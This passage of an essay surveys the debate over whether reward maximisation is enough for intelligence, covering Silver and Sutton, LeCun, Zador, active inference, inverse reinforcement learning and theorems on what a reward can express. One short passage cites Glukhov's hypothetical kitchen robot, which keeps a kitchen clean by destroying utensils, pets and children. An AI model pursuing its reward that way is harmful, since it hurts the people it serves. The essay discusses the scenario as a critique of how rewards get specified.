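Silver and colleagues say that their main hypothesis is "agnostic to the nature of the agent". It would therefore hold even if engineers or evolution had produced every component of a successful agent, as long as those components served reward. This makes it compatible with Loosemore's point that the added parts may account for most of the agent's success.

Silver and colleagues also offer no theoretical guarantee that an agent will learn from a reasonable amount of experience (sample efficiency). How fast abilities emerge and how far they develop will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent, and in some artificial environments learning will fail altogether. Irpan and Kurenkov had complained about this. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from its own value estimates, its predictions of what it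 will observe and the behaviour of others, as well as from reward. They admit that the difficulty has led many researchers to work on simplified problems, but say they would rather face it directly.

"Reward Is Enough" also argues that some knowledge must be innate. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn what lions do. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and designers supply it in machines. According to the paper, learned knowledge will matter more as environments become richer and lives longer, because nobody could equip an agent in advance for both the Arctic and the savannah.

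Together, these concessions cover most of the critics' points about mechanism. They don't undermine the first claim, because it is about what the abilities are for. Similarly, knowing that a heart valve stops blood from flowing backwards explains why animals have valves, but not how an embryo grows one.

Loosemore denied that one reward could ever govern a system as intelligent as a person, but Silver and colleagues expect general intelligence to come from maximising a single reward in a single complex environment. As evidence, they cite agents that have learned broad skills within Go, chess, Atari games and robotic grasping, though they acknowledge that all of these are far narrower than an animal's environment.

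### Why prediction or imitation would fall short

"Reward is enough" considers several alternatives to reward. It argues that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing what to do. An agent might foresee perfectly that one path leads to food and another off a cliff, and still have no reason to choose one over the other. The paper makes a related criticism of theories on which the brain minimises surprise, such as active inference, arguing that they do not yield an intelligence that one could direct towards many goals.

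Imitation provides actions, but the agent can copy only what somebody has already done. A large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts would not show how to build a nut harvester. Similarly, Silver and colleagues accept that training on text has solved many linguistic problems, but they doubt that any body of text could contain the right words for handling a new disease or a rival's new grievance. A speaker facing such a situation has to try things and see how people respond.

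These arguments show that a capable agent needs to interact with the world and to have some way of preferring one outcome to another, but not that the preference must take the form of a reward. A McGill University lecturer whose slides are also titled *Reward is Enough* seems to have noticed this, and suggests that a better title might be "Interaction + Goals are enough". The slides don't name the lecturer and say only that they follow the paper, so the suggestion cannot be treated as a concession by any of the paper's four authors. The lecturer also calls the paper a thought experiment and thinks that most environments used in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough to test it.

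The arguments also apply only to prediction and imitation in isolation. They do not apply to a system that learns to predict, copies people and then improves through reward, and the success of such a system would not show that reward alone could have produced the same result.

### The Bitter Lesson

Part of the authors' confidence in learning comes from a view of AI's history that Sutton (2019) had set out two years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods using far more computation then overtake those programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods defeated programs that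 contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that designers should build in only methods that can discover things, not what people have already discovered.

Defenders of reinforcement learning often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but it recommends search and learning, and is not mainly about reward. Search was one of Loosemore's clever additions. The 1997 chess program hardly learned at all, and the speech recognisers learned from recorded data. Sutton's history counts against demonstrations, hand-made reward terms and hand-chosen representations, but it supports planning and large-scale prediction as much as reward.

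### Learning from experience

By 2025, language models trained on human text had become far more general than any game-playing program. Silver and Sutton (2025) accept this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They argue that training on human data made that move possible but also limited what agents could achieve, because an agent that copies people or seeks their approval cannot discover what they would fail to recognise. They predict that agents will increasingly learn from long streams of their own experience, planning with a model of the world and taking their rewards from measurable consequences. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from a person who ate the cake and said whether it was good, rather than from an expert who approved the recipe before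 the cake was baked.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton still think that a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but they recognise that such an agent might be no use to anyone who wanted it to do something else. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the user's wishes and measurements of the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the network over time. In the argument of "Reward is enough" (2021), the choice of reward hardly mattered, whereas in the later proposal it requires a learned component and continual human feedback. The two positions are consistent, since the first concerns what an agent could learn to do and the second whether people can direct it, but the later proposal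 adds a substantial part to the system.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more while interacting with software that checks proofs. Most of its data therefore came from this interaction, but we can't tell from these figures whether the program could have started without the human proofs.

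Sutton took a harder line later that year in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why a language model could not provide the starting knowledge for an agent that then learned from experience. Sutton replied that a model trained to predict text has no goal, so nothing it produces counts as right or wrong, and it has no knowledge for an agent to start from. He granted that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", because researchers become attached to it. He treated mathematics as a special case because a system there does have a goal, finding a proof, but AlphaProof is still hard to reconcile with his claim that starting with human knowledge has "always" turned out badly.

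Patel also asked whether reward carries too little information to teach an agent everything it needs. Sutton answered by describing an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the present situation, and a model of what actions lead to. He said the model is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it by acting and seeing what happens, and reward is a small but crucial part of what the model predicts. Sutton evidently does not think that reward alone teaches an agent most of what it knows.

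Sutton also had an answer to the problem of long delays. Someone founding a company may wait ten years for the payoff, but each sign of progress raises the predicted chance of success, and that increase acts as a reward for the step that caused it, a process known as learning from prediction errors. A first-time founder, like Loosemore's college student, has no earlier attempts to learn from, so the predictions must generalise from other experience. Later in the interview Sutton said that the field has no good automated methods for making learning generalise well. Where current systems do generalise well, he said, "The researchers did it." Loosemore also points to this hidden contribution by researchers, but he thinks it discredits reward learning, while Sutton considers it a problem that better learning methods will solve.

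Both men have since started companies. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton cofounded Oak Lab with Javed, his former student, to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, a milder verdict than he gave Patel. He and Javed reject training agents on synthetic data because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator.

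Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion without an established product. The company planned a "superlearner" that would not depend on large human datasets. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) described its approach as the one DeepMind had used for games. A generally capable system built this way, with little human data, would be much better evidence for the 2021 conjecture than AlphaZero or AlphaProof.

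## Views that give reward a smaller role or replace it

Silver's new company is betting that an agent can discover nearly everything on its own by pursuing reward. Other researchers agree that an agent needs some source of preferences, but think most of its knowledge comes from prediction or evolution. A few explain action by a principle that does not include reward.

### Prediction supplies the knowledge

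In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict without labels or rewards was the cake itself, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He was comparing how much information each method gives the learner. A chess program that receives only a win, loss or draw at the end of a game gets less than two bits. A program that predicts the next frame of a video gets feedback on every pixel. LeCun estimated that reward provides a few bits once in a while, while prediction provides millions of bits per sample.

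The count overstates the value of prediction, because most of the bits in a video record details an agent rarely needs to know, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. It also depends on rewards being scarce. A year later the roboticist Pieter Abbeel answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. He and colleagues at OpenAI had trained a simulated robot arm using a method that counted a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt to reach wherever the arm had ended up, so even failures could earn a reward.

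In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes an agent that learns a model of the world by predicting what it will observe. A fixed module computes a cost, which stands for something like pain or hunger, and a trained critic estimates future costs. The agent then searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. In lectures, LeCun advises engineers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of this kind of planning. He would keep it only for correcting the model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

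LeCun's agent minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so it is still solving a reinforcement learning problem by Sutton and Barto's definition. But LeCun rejects trial and error as the main source of knowledge. Sutton told Patel that an agent does not learn its model from reward, so his view is closer to LeCun's than LeCun's cake analogy suggests.

In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained by prediction on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it could plan, without any reward, how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. The tasks were short and simple, but the result shows that a system can learn usable knowledge of how to act through prediction. LeCun's view would be hard to defend if an agent trained on reward alone learned about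 a rich environment from equally little experience. Language models, which learn to predict text before they receive any reward, provide a larger test.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes a similar division within the brain. According to his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the cortex, the cerebellum and several other regions start life with no useful knowledge and learn from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do not learn. Genes specify the circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which respond to things like sweetness or injury by sending reward signals and triggering reflexes.

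Suppose a child tastes cake for the first time. The brainstem detects sugar and issues a reward, and the learning part of the brain comes to associate cake with reward. The next day the child thinks of going to the kitchen. Predictive learning has taught the child that the cake is there, and the expected reward makes the child want it, so this thought wins out over others.

Byrnes gives reward a much larger role than LeCun, who compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. He regards the brain as a model-based reinforcement learning system, so he disagrees with Loosemore, who denied that reward could govern a whole mind. Detailed inborn knowledge in the cortex would count against Byrnes's theory, as would a motive that no circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem could produce. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play-fight, which fits the theory. Social motives are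 harder to explain. A person can feel terrible on learning that a friend is disappointed in them, but the brainstem does not understand friendship, and Byrnes considers how it could produce the right signal an unsolved problem.

### Evolution supplies the structure

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks learning of every kind explains less of animal behaviour than people usually assume. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he points out that animals can do many things before they have had time to learn them. Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Mice of two related species dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents. On this view, evolution supplies most of the brain's structure, and reward, like other learning signals, adjusts it.

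The genome is too small to specify a brain by listing every connection. A human brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons and at least $10^{14}$ connections. Naming one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it is about 600,000 times too small. Zador concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that evolution has selected rules that produce useful circuits.

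One could read the same numbers as an argument for learning, since something must determine what the genes leave open. The burrowing mice show that short rules can produce elaborate behaviour, but not how much of human reasoning has the same origin. Zador's view would lose support if such behaviour disappeared in animals raised without the relevant experience, or if a network with random initial connections learned an animal's skills from no more experience than the animal gets.

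Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains how a process as crude as evolution can produce fast learners. A company whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt gets one bit of information about billions of decisions, such as whom to hire and what to sell. Selection among many companies would eventually favour good decisions, but only if successful companies could copy themselves, which they do badly. Richer signals make learning much faster. One program that learned a model of a pole-balancing task solved it in as few as 10 attempts, whereas policy-gradient methods can struggle to solve it in 10,000. But a fast learner may have a faulty model or pursue a signal that is only loosely connected to success, so Gwern pairs it with a slow process that selects only on results.

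DeepMind built such a pair of processes for a video game in which teams capture each other's flags. Each of 30 agents learned by reinforcement learning from points scored during the game. Because an agent can collect many points while its team loses, a second process judged the agents by whether they won. After each set of matches, it replaced weak agents with copies of better ones, altering, among other things, how much reward each agent gave itself for different events. The inner process may also work without further changes to the network. In a maze where food sometimes switches sides, a network with a memory can learn, over many runs of slow training, to count recent failures and change sides after a few. Once trained, it adapts to a switch using only its memory.

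This scheme still uses reward. The flag-capturing agents learned from it directly, and the outer process can be reinforcement learning too. But Gwern distinguishes between the signal an agent learns from and the result that determines whether the agent survives.

Gwern thinks that pain serves as the slow outer process within a person, because it keeps plans consistent with the facts about the body. Researchers made gloves and socks that warned people who cannot feel pain about heat and pressure, but the wearers ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some wearers switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. This is good evidence that a learner needs some signals it cannot disable. Pain is an odd example of a slow process, though, since it acts within seconds. It looks more like a reward that evolution has built in. Still, people who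 cannot feel pain go on injuring themselves, which supports Gwern's argument that fast learners need an outside check.

Silver and colleagues can reply that evolution is itself a kind of reward maximisation. In "Reward is enough" they describe reproductive success as "one possible reward signal" that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. Glukhov (2022) rejects this in *Reward is not enough*. He argues that most genetic variation is neutral, so evolution moves through possible traits without an objective, and reproduction only keeps the process going. He also cites the fact that plants have the greatest biomass of any kind of organism, and that primates gave up litters for single births. These examples are weak, because Silver and colleagues don't claim that intelligence is the only way to reproduce, and a parent that has fewer young but tends them better may have more grandchildren.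 His point about neutral variation is stronger, but selection could still explain complex organs such as eyes even if most genetic changes made no difference.

Even if the reply succeeds, it does not show that reward explains learning within a lifetime. Most of an animal's descendants are born after its death, so it cannot use their number to correct its behaviour. A spider that hunts from birth may owe the skill to selection for reproductive success, but it did not learn the skill from reward. Sutton and Barto similarly leave evolutionary methods out of their main subject because the individuals do not learn while they interact with their environment. Explaining an animal's own learning by reward requires the further claim that evolution gave the animal an internal reward signal and that the animal learns from it. Byrnes believes something like this, but the claim needs its own evidence.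 The appeal to evolution supports what Silver and colleagues say about the purpose of abilities. It gives little support to their conjecture that one agent could acquire those abilities by trial and error, since evolution needed vast numbers of organisms over billions of years.

### Controlling what one perceives

William Powers explained behaviour through feedback instead of reward. *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) argues that an organism acts to keep its perceptions close to the values it wants, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. His perceptual control theory calls these values references.

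Suppose a driver wants to stay in the middle of a lane. Let $p$ be the car's perceived distance from the middle in centimetres, with positive numbers to the right, and let $r$ be the reference, here 0. A crosswind pushes the car by $d = 20$, and steering shifts it by $o$. At each moment the driver corrects half of the remaining error:

$$p = o + d, \qquad e = r - p, \qquad o \leftarrow o + 0.5\,e$$

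When the wind begins, $o = 0$, so the car is 20 cm off and the error is −20. The driver steers left until $o = -10$, which leaves the car 10 cm off. The next corrections bring $o$ to −15 and then −17.5, and the distance falls to 5 cm and then 2.5 cm. Eventually the steering almost exactly cancels the wind. The driver does this without predicting anything, estimating any values or needing to know that there is a wind.

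Steering depends on the driver's chosen position as well as the wind. If the driver decides to move 30 cm to the left, the same wind goes with $o = -50$ instead of $-20$. Someone who recorded only the wind and the steering might miss this and conclude that wind is a stimulus and steering the response. In Powers's theory, such decisions come from higher loops, which set the references of lower ones. For example, the driver changes position to overtake, and overtakes to arrive on time. Some psychologists similarly explain habits by repetition alone, without any estimates of value.

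Reward plays a part in Powers's account of how control loops form. Organisms inherit reference values for bodily quantities such as temperature. When a quantity strays too far from its reference value, the nervous system starts changing its own loops at random, and it stops when the error shrinks. Food seems to reinforce an action because it removes the error that was driving the changes. This process is close to trial-and-error learning from a reward, and it scales poorly, as other blind searches do.

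Powers devised a test for what an organism is controlling. The experimenter disturbs a quantity and checks whether it moves as far as it would if nothing opposed the disturbance. If wind pushes a car 20 cm to the right and it stays there, the driver is not controlling its position in the lane. A failed test rules out only that quantity, so it doesn't refute the theory. Skilled action without feedback is a more general problem for the theory. In experiments in the 1970s, trained monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm could still point it at a target without seeing it. A loop that compares the arm's perceived position with a reference can't explain how they did this.

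### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, treats action as a way of making predictions come true. The agent has a model of how its actions change the world and how the world produces its observations. It also has preferences, in the form of a probability distribution $C$ that gives high probability to the states it wants to be in. For each plan $a$ it predicts a distribution of future states, $Q(s \mid a)$, and it favours the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

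$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,C(s)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk, $\sum_s Q(s \mid a)\ln[Q(s \mid a)/C(s)]$, measures how far the predicted states differ from the preferred ones, and is zero when the two distributions match. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent's observations $o$ would be even if it knew the state. A plan therefore scores well if it leads to preferred states and to places where the agent can infer the state from its observations. When the agent still has to learn its model, further terms favour plans that would help it learn. The same quantity thus drives both exploration and the pursuit of goals, without a separate exploration bonus.

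Silver and colleagues doubted that anyone could direct such an agent towards many goals. An agent that only avoided surprises could sit in a dark room forever. Defenders answer that the goals are in $C$, so an agent that strongly expects to be fed will find hunger surprising and look for food. This answer works, but it means that free energy alone does not determine what the agent should do. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, accept that somebody has to specify the preferences, and compare this to designing a reward function. Engineers sometimes reuse the reward from an existing reinforcement learning task, one of several options that *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes.

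Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice of preferences matters on a grid of nine squares. The agents had to get from one corner to the opposite one, and only 6 of their 256 possible plans succeeded. Ten agents had a strong preference for a particular square at every step, and from the eighth run onwards they all reached the goal every time. Agents that preferred only the final corner did worse, but they learned more about the grid and found all six routes. They also came to overrate plans they had seldom tried, because a vague prediction can count as closer to the goal than a confident prediction of the wrong square. The designer supplied the intermediate preferences, which helped the agents much as hand-made reward terms help a reinforcement learner.

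Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the two frameworks recommend the same action. They turned rewards $R(s)$ into preferences:

$$C_\beta(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. Suppose being fed has a reward of 1 and being hungry 0, and the agent can observe its state exactly, so that only risk matters. With $\beta \approx 2.2$, the agent gives "fed" a preferred probability of 0.9. Plan A leaves it fed 90% of the time, and plan B all of the time. Plan A matches the preference exactly, so its risk is 0. Plan B has a risk of $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11, so the agent chooses A and sometimes goes hungry. With $\beta = 5$, the preferred probability rises to 0.993, the risks become about 0.18 for A and 0.007 for B, and the agent switches to B.

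As $\beta$ grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one that keeps most options open. But the standard active inference program scores an action by adding up all the possible continuations, including ones it would never choose once it got there. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this method is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead. A newer version, which works backwards from the last decision and assumes that later actions will also be the best ones available, maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

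These proofs assume that the agent already knows the rewards and what its actions lead to, and that it infers its current state exactly. They concern planning and do not show that either framework learns faster or is more general. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) presents one kind of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a precise preference about one outcome, called reward, and only vague preferences about the rest. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, instead interpret expected free energy as a value with the sign reversed. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison of the two frameworks, acknowledges that one can read a reward as the logarithm of a preference or vice versa, which makes the distinction partly false.

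Da Costa and colleagues propose testing whether active inference or reward maximisation better fits people's choices. They note that people explore deliberately and like to keep their options open, but a reward maximiser would explore too, because exploration often leads to more reward later. A better test would offer people information that could not affect any later reward. If they never gave up anything to get it, that would count against active inference. People do sometimes give something up for such information, though a defender of reward can explain this by adding an intrinsic reward for finding things out.

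### What a single reward leaves out

Some critics don't propose a replacement for reward. "Reward is enough" argues that a kitchen robot would acquire many abilities by maximising cleanliness. Glukhov replies that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. A designer has to forbid this beforehand and also settle trade-offs, such as how much breakage to accept for how much speed. The destructive robot would still need many abilities, so Glukhov's objection is to the choice of reward, not to the claim that reward produces abilities.

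Glukhov also distinguishes optimisation from invention. If a message may arrive damaged, one remedy is to send it several times. Each repetition makes an error less likely but adds to the amount sent, and trial and error can find the best number of copies. Another remedy is to attach a short summary from which the receiver can repair the damage. Glukhov argues that adjusting the number of copies can never lead to this idea, and that inventions are human creations. A result from later in 2022 weakens the second claim. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero that learned from reward, found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 47 multiplications, where the best known method had taken 49. People had turned the problem into a game for it, so Glukhov could still say that the program did not choose the problem or devise the setting.

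Glukhov's argument about commitment is harder to answer. People start companies even though the typical founder can expect to gain little or nothing, and they stay in marriages and friendships without recalculating the benefits. He thinks intelligence includes keeping to a course despite new information, and that maximising reward cannot explain this. A defender of reward maximisation could reply that founders value independence as well as money, or that keeping promises brings more reward in the long run. Glukhov objects, much as Chomsky did to Skinner's use of "reinforcement", that once the reward includes everything a founder might care about, nobody can say what the founder is maximising.

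In *Reward is not enough*, from his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert grants that a reward function describing a person's aims probably exists, but doubts that anyone could find it. The function may keep changing, so that any version an engineer recovers is already out of date, and small errors in that version could do real harm. His main concern is systems that serve many people at once. A video site that maximises one number for all its users has to weigh one person's enjoyment against another's. Lambert imagines an app that could measure dopamine and asks whether it should favour the users with the highest peaks. More data about each user would not answer that question, because the data would not provide a scale for comparing users.

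## Whether "behaviour maximises reward" can be tested

A founder who keeps a failing company going might be maximising money, independence or a reputation for keeping promises. If defenders of the claim that behaviour maximises reward can pick whichever of these fits after seeing what the founder does, no founder's behaviour can count against it. They can also count any successful method as reinforcement learning, as Sutton and Barto's broad definition allows. With both freedoms, the claim that intelligent behaviour comes from reinforcement learning cannot be proved wrong, and it cannot help anyone predict what an animal or a machine will do next.

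### Fitting a reward to any behaviour

Suppose a man taps every lamp post on his way to work. An observer who knows his policy $\pi$ can write down a reward that he maximises:

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An observer can make a man's routine maximise reward by assigning a reward of 1 to each action in it and less to any departure. The same method works for a man who crosses the road to avoid lamp posts. If his behaviour depends on what happened earlier in the day, the observer can add those events to the state.

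Engineers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer wants to explain.

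Many more informative rewards also fit the same behaviour. An observer can assign each state any number $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ from the starting state:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If an addition to the reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, the ranking of policies stays the same. Other additions can change the ranking. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for slowing down, she can collect the reward forever by alternating slow days with fast ones.

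### The charge of emptiness

Herbert Roitblat, who called the reward-is-enough hypothesis almost meaningless in a TechTalks article, thinks the argument for it is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to Molière's joke about a student who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

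He also suspects that some abilities serve no purpose of their own. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin similarly criticised colleagues who looked for an advantage in every trait. Their example was St Mark's in Venice, where putting a dome on four arches unavoidably created triangular spaces between the arches, which now look designed for their mosaics. An observer who assumes that every ability serves reward would never notice that one was a by-product.

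Roitblat's other objection is that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has produced. A mouse put in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. Pigeons suited behaviourists partly because they peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, a search procedure and a network whose only possible outputs were moves and forecasts, so the program never had to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns.

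The objections that the thesis is circular and that it leaves out sources of behaviour cannot both apply to the same claim, because no fact about mice or AlphaZero can count against a circular thesis. The first applies to the claim that every ability can be understood as serving reward, and the second to the conjecture that an agent could acquire those abilities by trial and error.

Silver and colleagues can answer the first objection with their stronger claim, that abilities arise from rewards not chosen to produce them. The reward for collecting pebbles is not defined in terms of language or engineering. An experimenter could therefore fix such a reward in advance, train an agent and see whether abilities outside its definition appear. AlphaZero passed a small test of this kind when it learned openings and endgames from wins and losses.

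A failure would be harder to interpret. If a pebble-collecting agent never learned to speak, Silver and colleagues could blame a poor environment or a weak learning algorithm. Their hypothesis is testable only if someone specifies beforehand how rich the environment and how capable the agent must be.

### A goal that a simple reward cannot express

The older reward hypothesis, that a reward can express every goal, is precise enough to examine mathematically. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked what a designer can express with a reward that depends only on the present step. In one version, the designer labels each policy acceptable or unacceptable and needs a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

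Suppose a driver covers two stretches of road and must keep to the same side on both. Always left is acceptable and so is always right, but changing sides is not. Let the rewards on the first stretch be $a$ for left and $b$ for right, and on the second stretch $c$ for left and $d$ for right. The four policies then have these returns:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Left, left | $a + \gamma c$ |
| Right, right | $b + \gamma d$ |
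| Left, right | $a + \gamma d$ |
| Right, left | $b + \gamma c$ |

The first two returns add up to $a + b + \gamma(c+d)$, and so do the last two. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat both unacceptable ones, because the first sum would then have to be larger. In particular, if always-left and always-right are both optimal, then left and right are each optimal on each stretch, and a driver who mixes them gets the same return.

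Abel and colleagues use a two-state example that requires opposite actions, which is equivalent to requiring the same action if the labels are swapped in one state. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must then always move that way. Such cases are common. The researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with no suitable reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

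This theorem limits the tasks a designer can specify with a reward. It applies, for example, to a designer who would accept driving on the left or on the right, but not a mixture. It hardly limits an observer, who sees a particular driver keep left and can explain that behaviour with a reward for matching the driver's policy.

Memory removes the limit. If the state on the second stretch includes the side the driver used on the first, the reward can be 1 for staying on that side and 0 for changing. Both consistent policies now earn 1 and both mixtures earn 0. With unlimited memory a reward can express far more. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from an agent whose preferences over whole histories fit a utility function $u$. They define the reward for a new experience $t$, after a history $h$, as the change in utility:

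$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. A real agent may not be able to compute them, because it would have to remember everything that has happened to it. Unlimited memory also makes the fitting problem worse for an observer, since a reward that can depend on the whole past can be made to fit any pattern of behaviour.

### The conditions for a scalar reward

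Bowling and colleagues went on to prove exactly when a reward can do without that memory. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, including gambles between them. A single reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express the goal if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
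2. Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

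The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and guarantee a utility function. The fifth gives utility the form that reinforcement learning requires, an immediate reward plus a discounted future:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The driver breaks the fifth condition, which allows earlier experience to weaken a preference but not to reverse it. Left is better on the second stretch if the driver kept left on the first, and worse if the driver kept right.

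Independence excludes some perfectly ordinary goals. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average emissions within a limit. It has three plans for the day:

| Plan | Earnings | Emissions relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | exactly at the limit |
| B | 900 | 10 kg over |
| C | 500 | 10 kg under |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning to choose between two options. A coin toss between A and C earns 500 on average, with emissions 5 kg under the limit. A toss between B and C earns 700 and meets the limit exactly, so the company prefers it. Adding the same chance of C to both A and B has reversed the company's preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals that constrain an average can violate both independence and continuity.

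People also break these conditions in psychological experiments. Bowling and colleagues do not count this against the reward hypothesis, because a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. The distinction is sensible, but it gives an observer another way to explain away contrary evidence, since any departure from the best policy can be called a mistake. To test the claim, the observer has to say beforehand which mistakes the agent will make.

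### One reward or several

Vamplew and colleagues accept that intelligence involves maximising reward but think it takes several reward signals. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid injury and find a mate, and cannot always do all of these at once. Silver and colleagues had already argued in "Reward is enough" that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

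Combining needs into one reward with simple weights does not always work. Suppose a squirrel needs both food and water to survive and has three plans for the day. Eating brings 10 units of food and no water, drinking brings 10 units of water and no food, and doing some of each brings 4 units of both. With a weight of $w$ on food and $1-w$ on water, the plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and $4$. For any $w$, one of the first two scores at least 5, so a squirrel that maximises the weighted sum never picks the only plan that keeps it alive.

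A single reward can still solve this problem if it isn't a weighted sum. For example, it could equal the smaller of the day's two totals, which gives the plans 0, 0 and 4. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such a reward arrives only at the end of the day, which slows learning, and that the squirrel must keep track of both totals to choose well. They ask why an agent that has the separate totals should not use them directly. Combining the totals into one daily reward also fixes in advance what the agent averages. A squirrel that could store both food and water might eat one day and drink the next, averaging 5 of each, but the daily reward would score this policy at 0 because one of the totals would be 0 every day.

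They also argue from biology that no single objective can govern an animal, because food is worth more when the animal is hungry and water when it is thirsty. This argument is weaker, because Sutton and Barto treat the body as part of the environment, so the state can include hunger and thirst, and the reward for a drink can depend on them.

The argument about changing goals is stronger, and it can be tested. Suppose one squirrel has learned to predict separately how much food and how much water each place provides, while another has learned only their combined value under its usual needs. When those needs change, the first can immediately weigh its predictions differently, but the second needs new experience. Even if both had maximised the same reward until then, an experimenter could tell them apart by changing their needs, and would learn something about how each squirrel learns.

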